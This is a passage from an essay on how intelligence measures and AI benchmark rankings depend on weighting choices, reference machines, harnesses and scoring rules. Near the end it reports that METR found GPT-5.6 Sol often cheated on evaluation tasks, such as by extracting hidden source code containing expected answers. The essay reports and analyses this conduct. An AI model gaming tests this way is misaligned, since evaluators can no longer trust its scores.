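It is weak evidence about the choice of machine, however. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and each agent played with the best settings that a search had found for it, so Q(λ) could hardly have scored lower than Q(0) on any machine, apart from sampling error and gaps in the search. Comparing MC-AIXI with the Q-learners is more informative because they have different strengths, and their order depended on the length of the run. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learns slowly at first, while the other agents kept their relative order. The length of a run plays the role of the horizon, so this is an actual case of the slow learner and the steady agent.

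Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order of reward and observation. The results were qualitatively the same. The swap is a renaming in Müller's sense, so some renamings evidently make little difference. But these are all small changes to BF, and they had not tried any other machine. They expect a machine like the programming language Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one like Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules.

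Later work has mostly tested more agents. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the original experiments and got similar results for Freq and the Q-learners but different values for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions had some effect. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks to choose actions directly. The best scores were similar after long training but differed greatly after short training. These tests again used BF with 5 symbols. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) tested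 another kind of neural network agent. Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the same agents on an unrelated machine, which would be the most direct check of whether the ranking depends on the machine.

Tests with other kinds of environment provide some evidence. Legg and Veness mention experiments by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in small worlds with three, six or nine states, where people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these worlds suit algorithms. This is plausible, but it means judging the environments by whether they rank people highest. Someone who chooses the weights to fit a ranking can't then use them to justify it.

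AIQ is a family of measures with a recommended default. It yields a single measure once someone has fixed the language, the number of symbols, the length of a run and the limit on computing time. Legg and Hutter had suggested reducing the dependence on the choice of machine in another way, by letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. AIXI would then score highly on any machine. But Legg and Veness accept that the machine still matters for more limited agents, which are the only agents anyone can build.

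### Anchoring the measure to the world

Perhaps the weights should reflect the world that agents live in. Hibbard points out that some agents do better on Earth than AIXI because they start with considerable knowledge of it. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, for example, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Legg and Veness also consider a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. In the extreme case, the machine would simulate reality, and each challenge would have the same probability in the test as in the world. They set this aside because such a machine would be much harder to develop.

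The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave this idea a general form in 2010. His "pragmatic general intelligence" replaces weights based on program length with two probability distributions, ν for environments and γ for the goals an agent might have in each environment. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, the measure is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi},$$

where the last term is how well agent π achieves goal g in environment μ. Goertzel defines intelligence relative to ν and γ, so his formula states its parameters openly. The separate distribution for goals matters, because a complete description of a kitchen doesn't reveal whether the cook should save time or avoid waste.

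François Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to a scope of tasks, the system's priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience. Roughly, a system gets more credit for reaching a required level of skill if the task demands more generalisation, and less if the system needed more priors and experience to get there. In Hibbard's example, built-in knowledge of roads makes the car a better agent for our world, but Chollet's definition counts that knowledge against the car's intelligence because it explains part of the car's skill. Both views start from the real world, yet they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

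Chollet's measure also needs weights for the tasks. Suppose two tasks demand equal generalisation. System X reaches the required skill with 100 bits of priors and experience on the first task and 400 bits on the second, while system Y needs 200 bits on each. If credit is one divided by the number of bits, and the first task has weight w, then X scores w/100 + (1 − w)/400 and Y scores 1/200. X ranks higher only if w is more than one third. The measure also still depends on a reference machine, because Chollet uses program lengths to measure priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising.

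Chollet also designed a test, described in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, in which the candidate has to work out a hidden rule from grid puzzles and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which administers the test, has since added a harder version and one in which AI agents play video games. A test like this has to fix the scope to produce a score, and moving from grids to games changes the scope.

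One can also base a measure on human performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the test batteries that psychologists have developed for separate human abilities. It scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This makes a vague target concrete, and it has a clear advantage over a single overall test, where one ability can make up for the lack of another and so hide it. But combining the results into one percentage requires deciding how much each ability counts. Using well-educated adults as the standard is also a choice, since a benchmark based on another group, such as sailors or nurses, would be just as human.

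Anchoring the weights to how often problems occur improves on choosing them without explanation, because it makes part of the choice a factual question. People can count how often a certain kind of problem occurs and check whether its weight matches, whereas a preference for one universal machine over another can't be checked against any fact.

The facts don't determine whose problems to count, though, or from what period. Agent A ranks above B when the first environment in the opening example has a weight of more than 3/7. If 60 per cent of the work people give to machines resembled that environment, and the share fell to 35 per cent ten years later, A would go from ranking above B to ranking below it, although neither agent had changed. One could fix the date or average over all of history, but would have to justify that choice. The environments an agent meets also depend partly on the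 agent, since good chess players enter chess tournaments.

Anchoring therefore justifies a parameter setting only for a particular purpose, such as the work of one of the two employers.

### Bennett's embodied account

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, traces the problem to the idea of intelligent software. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, so its performance in a given world depends on the interpreter as well as the program. AIXI, for example, is the best program only for a particular interpreter. Bennett infers that any claim about a program alone is subjective. He calls the habit of judging software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances.

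He is right about programs, but his point doesn't explain why Legg-Hutter scores vary. In the Legg-Hutter model, an agent is a rule that maps histories to actions, so it already includes whatever the hardware contributes. The reference machine affects the score through the weights on environments, and those weights would still depend on which reference machine was chosen even if every agent ran on the same computer.

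Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. The interpreter becomes the laws of nature, and the environment, with the mind inside it, runs on them. His main definitions, in slightly simpler words, are:

- A **state** is one way the environment could be, and a **fact** is a set of states, namely those in which it is true.
- A **vocabulary** is a chosen set of facts, normally finite, such as those about one particular computer.
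- A **statement** is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together, and its **completions** are the statements that contain it, including itself.
- A **task** consists of some statements as inputs and some of their completions as correct outputs.
- A **policy** is a statement that restricts which outputs to choose. It is correct if the outputs it allows are exactly the correct ones.
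- The **weakness** of a policy is the number of its completions.

For example, let the vocabulary contain three facts that can all hold at once: the light is red, the road is flooded, and the car stops. This gives eight statements, including the empty one. A driver has learned that, when the input is "red", the correct outputs are those that include "stop". The policies "stop" and "red, stop" are both correct for this task. "Stop" has four completions and "red, stop" has two, so "stop" is weaker. If a flooded road also calls for stopping, only "stop" remains correct.

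Bennett equates intelligence with learning from few examples and holds that the best method is to choose the weakest correct policy. He defines the utility of intelligence for a task as the number of completions of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Where extra intelligence would not help, as in finding meaning in random noise, a weaker policy gains nothing. His Proposition 1 gives an upper bound on intelligence for a given task, reached by combining a vocabulary that maximises utility with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. A vocabulary of all possible facts reaches the bound, but no system with finite resources could use it.

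The result assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. He relies on his earlier paper for the proof that, when tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to be correct for a new task. The definitions above don't seem to imply this. For example, the inputs "red" and "flooded" have six completions between them, so there are 64 possible sets of correct outputs. "Stop" is the correct policy for exactly one of these sets, and "red, stop" for exactly one other. The same is true for any inputs, so every policy is correct for equally many tasks, excluding tasks in which all outputs are correct. Equal weights therefore produce a tie, as they did in the no-free-lunch result.

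A looser standard does favour weak policies. If a policy must allow every correct output but may also allow wrong ones, "stop" passes for eight of the 64 sets and "red, stop" for four. Anyone proposing this standard would have to explain why it is the right one, since it also favours a policy that allows everything.

Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. For example, "red, stop" and "round, stop" could be policies for road signs that each have a single colour and shape. If the vocabulary consists of "red", "round", "triangular" and "stop", then "red, stop" has three completions and "round, stop" has two. Replacing "triangular" with "green" reverses the numbers. Whichever of colour and shape has fewer words in the vocabulary therefore seems the better guide. "Stop" alone is weaker than either policy, so the comparison matters only for tasks that rule it out.

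Bennett can avoid this by allowing every possible fact, as in his upper bound. A policy that consists of one fact is then weaker the more states that fact is true in. But this requires knowing how many states there are. Distinguishing ten shades of red multiplies the states in which a sign is red, and distinguishing ten sizes of circle multiplies those in which it is round. If physics supplies a definite list of states, the count is objective. Bennett assumes that there are states but says nothing about their structure, so his definitions do not provide the list. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) says that this approach moves the problem of interpretation outside the environment, not that it removes the problem. It also says that one can seek weak policies and simple ones at the same time. A theorist who did so would need a rule for when the two conflict.

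The account also treats every output as either correct or incorrect, so changing the standard for an acceptable result changes the task. Even if the upper bound is objective, it applies to only one task at a time. If one agent comes closer to the bound on one task and a second agent comes closer on another, ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts.

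## How far rankings of real systems depend on the choices

The reversal theorems rely on purpose-built environments and machines, whereas people who compare real systems use a few dozen ordinary tests. If systems that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, most weightings will put most pairs of systems in the same order. Being unable to prove any one weighting correct may then hardly matter. This is probably the best reply to the argument for explicit parameters, but it depends on whether real scores are correlated in this way.

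### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He explained this by a single underlying variable, g, now known as the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. The general factors of independently constructed sets of tests have correlated at more than 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

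A simple model explains how even moderate correlations can produce such close agreement. Suppose two examiners each use n tests and have no test in common. On every test, scores have a variance of 1, and any two tests correlate at r. The variance of an examiner's total is n, from the tests' own variances, plus r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tests. The covariance between the two totals is n²r, because each of the first examiner's n tests has covariance r with each of the second's. The correlation between the totals is therefore

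$$\rho = \frac{n^2 r}{n + n(n-1)r} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If scores also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the examiners disagree about the order of a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all pairs of people.

| Tests per examiner | Correlation between two tests | Correlation between totals | Pairs in a different order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10% |
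| 20 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 26% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 9% |

When each examiner uses 20 tests and r is 0.5, the two examiners rank about nine in ten pairs of people the same way, even though they have no tests in common. They disagree mostly about people with similar scores. The second examiner reverses the order of two people about 1 per cent of the time if their totals from the first differ by one standard deviation (15 points on the usual IQ scale), and about 41 per cent of the time if they differ by a tenth of a standard deviation.

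The agreement also requires each examiner to spread the weight over many tests. Let each examiner's weights add up to 1, and let h be the sum of their squares, which is the same for both examiners. The correlation between the totals is then r/(r + (1 − r)h). Equal weights make h equal to 1/n and give the formula above. If each weight is half the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), h is about 1/3 however many tests there are. With r at 0.5, the correlation is only 0.75, and the examiners disagree about 23 per cent of pairs. On one of Hibbard's machines, a single environment outweighs all the others, so h is effectively 1 and averaging does not improve the agreement.

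Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests. The reply to the argument for explicit parameters works on either account, since it depends only on the correlations.

### The same pattern in AI systems

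Language models have now taken enough of the same tests for researchers to look for a general factor in their scores. One of the first analyses, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered only 29 models and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a more general factor could lie behind them.

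Larger samples have mostly given a single dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 591 models and 12 tests and found a general factor that accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests and found one factor that accounts for 75 per cent, with every test strongly related to it. If all ten tests correlated equally, r would be about 0.75. By the formula above, the totals on two such sets of ten tests would then correlate at 0.97, and the two sets would order roughly 8 per cent of model pairs differently.

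Krakauer got an even higher figure, 90 per cent, for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. He also compared models from different periods on four of these tests. The first dimension's share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next group, and 64 per cent for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This may mean that newer models are more specialised. But the last group contains only four models, whose scores can vary along at most three dimensions, so the first dimension had to account for at least a third of the variation. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

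A general factor also makes it possible to compare systems that have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI research. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

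$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A computer then finds the numbers that best fit the known scores. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, gets 1.60, and GPT-5 gets 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 5, the formula predicts 12 per cent for GPT-4 and 96 per cent for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it predicts 40 and 66 per cent.

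As long as the slopes are positive, this formula predicts that the more capable of two models will score higher on every benchmark. If it were exactly right, that model would dominate the other, and no weighting could reverse their order. The quality of the fit therefore measures how close real systems come to dominance. On average, the formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent for those with more than 25. That is a good fit for a single number per model, but reversals are still possible. The formula predicted too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

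Ho and colleagues state that a single number cannot fully describe a system's capabilities. Their index also depends on which benchmarks it includes and how people divide them. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that such an index may put systems in the right order without measuring the distances between them. This matters more for claims about the speed of progress than for ranking.

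Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what a single number misses in the data behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the best sum for what remains, and so on. The first component gives positive weights to all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls this component "Claudiness".

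### Which systems and which tests

The correlation between two tests depends on who takes them. Suppose four language models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 at chess and 20, 40, 60 and 80 at reading. The two tests correlate perfectly, and any weighting gives the same ranking. If two chess engines that score 100 at chess and 0 at reading are added, the correlation falls from 1 to −0.61, and whether the engines rank first or last depends on the weights. The analyses above leave out such specialists because a chess engine cannot take a reading test in any useful sense, but the Legg-Hutter measure is meant to rank specialists like Deep Blue too.

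Mixing old and new systems has the opposite effect. Suppose that scores on two tests are unrelated within each of two generations of models, but the newer generation averages four standard deviations higher on both. If the generations are equally large, the tests correlate at 0.8 overall. Someone comparing an old model with a new one could then use almost any weights, but among new models, a score on one test would not help predict the score on the other.

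Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, in which the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73. One benchmark includes results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only recent models are more likely to disagree. Buyers and journalists mostly want to compare the best systems available at the same time, and the published correlations probably overstate how well benchmarks agree on those systems. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than a fifth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

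The choice of tests matters as much. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the three-factor and one-factor results partly to test batteries that were too narrow, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence. In principle, anyone can eliminate a general factor by adding tests. For any exam, one can define a reversed exam that gives marks only for wrong answers, and scores on the two correlate at −1. The set of all computable environments contains both. People have a good reason to leave out the reversed exam, since nobody wants wrong answers, but that reason comes from human purposes. The general factor therefore supports measures anchored to human tasks, but not a sum over every computable environment.

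It is also unclear how long the pattern will last. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at many tasks, and improving it makes a system better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want systems that do many things and developers pay for all of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, fits the contingent picture. The second component is also some evidence for that picture, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent picture is right, the correlations partly reflect developers' priorities and could weaken if developers specialised.

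### Two leading systems in different orders

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the company's own results are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for Astra and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for both on unsolved mathematical problems.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
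| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68 unsolved problems) | 2 solved | 0 solved |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 (several tests combined) | 61.2 | 65.7 |

On the unsolved problems and Humanity's Last Exam alone, two defensible ways of scaling the scores rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders when the tests have equal weight. Astra solved two of the 68 unsolved problems, or 2.9 per cent, and Fable 5.1 solved none. If we average the percentages, Fable 5.1 leads by 32.5 to 30.1, and Astra leads only if the unsolved problems have more than 73 per cent of the weight. If we first divide each score by the better of the two on that test, Astra gets 1 and 0.88, Fable 5.1 gets 0 and 1, and Astra leads once the unsolved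 problems have 11 per cent of the weight.

A lead of two problems to none could be luck, since each system had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. If the two systems were equally good, Astra would get both solutions by chance about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI ran Astra again on the two problems, and it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success was not luck. Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each, so it is less certain that it would fail again. Astra solved three more problems with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but these attempts were outside the benchmark's rules and the other systems did not get them.

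The difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 may disappear in later comparisons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Future models may have seen those solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing all models only on the problems that were still unsolved when the newest model's training data ended. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding memorized solutions, but if it excluded all 17 problems, Astra and Fable 5.1 would tie at 0 in the original run.

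OpenAI's table has 16 rows with capability scores for both systems, and Astra is ahead in 14 of them. If each row counted equally, Astra would win easily. However, OpenAI chose the rows, and two of them are versions of the same programming test, which would therefore get double weight. One of the two rows where Astra is behind is the Artificial Analysis index, which itself combines several tests. None of this is evidence against a general factor. Both systems would beat GPT-4 under any reasonable weighting of these tests, and they change places with each other because they are close.

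### One system, several scores

Evaluators have to decide how to run tests before they can weight the results. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of video games without instructions, requires a harness, the software that passes each screen to the AI system and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's systems and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on that harness, at a lower cost.

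The harness also changed how much other settings mattered. Astra has six levels of reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 at the maximum. It scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2) than at low effort. On the Provider Adapter, all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9. OpenAI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent, so Astra ranks above it on either harness if its best score is used, but would rank below it at low effort on the Standard harness.

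According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares systems under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a system does with the aids its maker designed for it. A fair ranking using the Provider Adapter would have to give each system its own maker's aids. As with Ann's notebook, the score depends on whether preserved reasoning counts as part of Astra or part of its surroundings. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run its own programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people who provided the human baseline had no such tools.

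Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. A time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

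- counting detected cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400;
- counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

An honest model with a 50-hour horizon would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule and below it under the other two. METR normally uses the first rule, but does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

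The third rule would fit the formal Legg-Hutter model best. In that model the reward defines the goal, so an agent that gets full reward by exploiting a fault in the test has achieved the goal. Testers who count this as failure have a different goal from the one their scoring program rewards. They are surely right to count it as failure if they want to know how well the system writes software. But finding the fault may take considerable skill, and someone interested in what the system could do to a badly secured computer would want the score to reflect that skill.

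Because these three numbers differed so much, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to judge that the system was not far ahead of its best rivals. This inference makes sense only if abilities rise together, so it is a practical use of the general factor. Ho and colleagues provide some support for it, since their capability numbers account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of earlier systems' time horizons.

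### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Choosing tests that agree can make a ranking more stable, but such tests cover a narrower range of abilities. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this trade-off in benchmarks that combine several tasks. They define diversity as how differently the tasks rank systems, from 0 when all tasks agree to 1 when their rankings are unrelated.

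To measure stability in benchmarks that average scores, they imagine replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Suppose a fraction α of the answers stays intact. A system that scored s on the task now scores

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)p,$$

where p is the score for matching random answers. Since p is the same for every system, only αs affects the ranking, and the change is equivalent to multiplying the task's weight by α. In the opening example, randomising half of the answers in the first environment would be enough to put B ahead of A. Zhang and Hardt let a computer search for the fractions that reorder the most pairs of systems, with α as low as about 1 per cent. Their test of stability is therefore also a direct test of how far a change of weights can alter a real ranking.

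Diversity and the share of reordered pairs correlated at 0.96 across seven such benchmarks and three artificial ones included for comparison. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reorder only 12 per cent of its pairs. The OpenLLM leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82. The search reordered 54 per cent of its pairs, slightly more than a random shuffle would, and moved one system by about 85 places out of 100. Even when no weight could fall by more than half, the search reordered 13 per cent of the leaderboard's pairs and moved one system by about 45 places.

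OpenLLM's figures are probably high partly because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of several thousand systems. Selecting systems by their average weakens the correlations between tasks, because a system that is poor at one task can reach the top 100 only by being good at others. But people look mainly at the top of a leaderboard, so this is the case that matters to them.

Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven benchmarks that rank systems by how often they beat other systems on a task. Arrow's theorem applies to these benchmarks, and as with the Borda count, adding a system can change the order of the others. The correlation between diversity and reordering was lower, at 0.61, possibly because they had to estimate missing scores. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding weaker systems could move one of the leading systems by at least half the length of the ranking. Their research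 group, Social Foundations of Computation, maintains *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for running these checks on new benchmarks.

Zhang and Hardt call the random answers an irrelevant change because they don't alter the order of systems within each task. Someone who had chosen the task weights for a reason would consider it relevant if one of them were divided by a hundred. But most benchmarks give every task the same weight, which is harder to justify.

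They also search for the most damaging weights, whereas the correlation formula applies to two ordinary sets of tests. With ordinary sets, a tester can keep the tests diverse and still get a stable ranking by using more of them. If individual tests correlate at only 0.1, two sets of 20 order 26 per cent of pairs differently, but two sets of 200 order only 9 per cent differently. This assumes that tests are as closely related across the two sets as within each. Adding 200 exam questions would make an exam ranking steadier, but that ranking could still differ from one based on unsolved problems.
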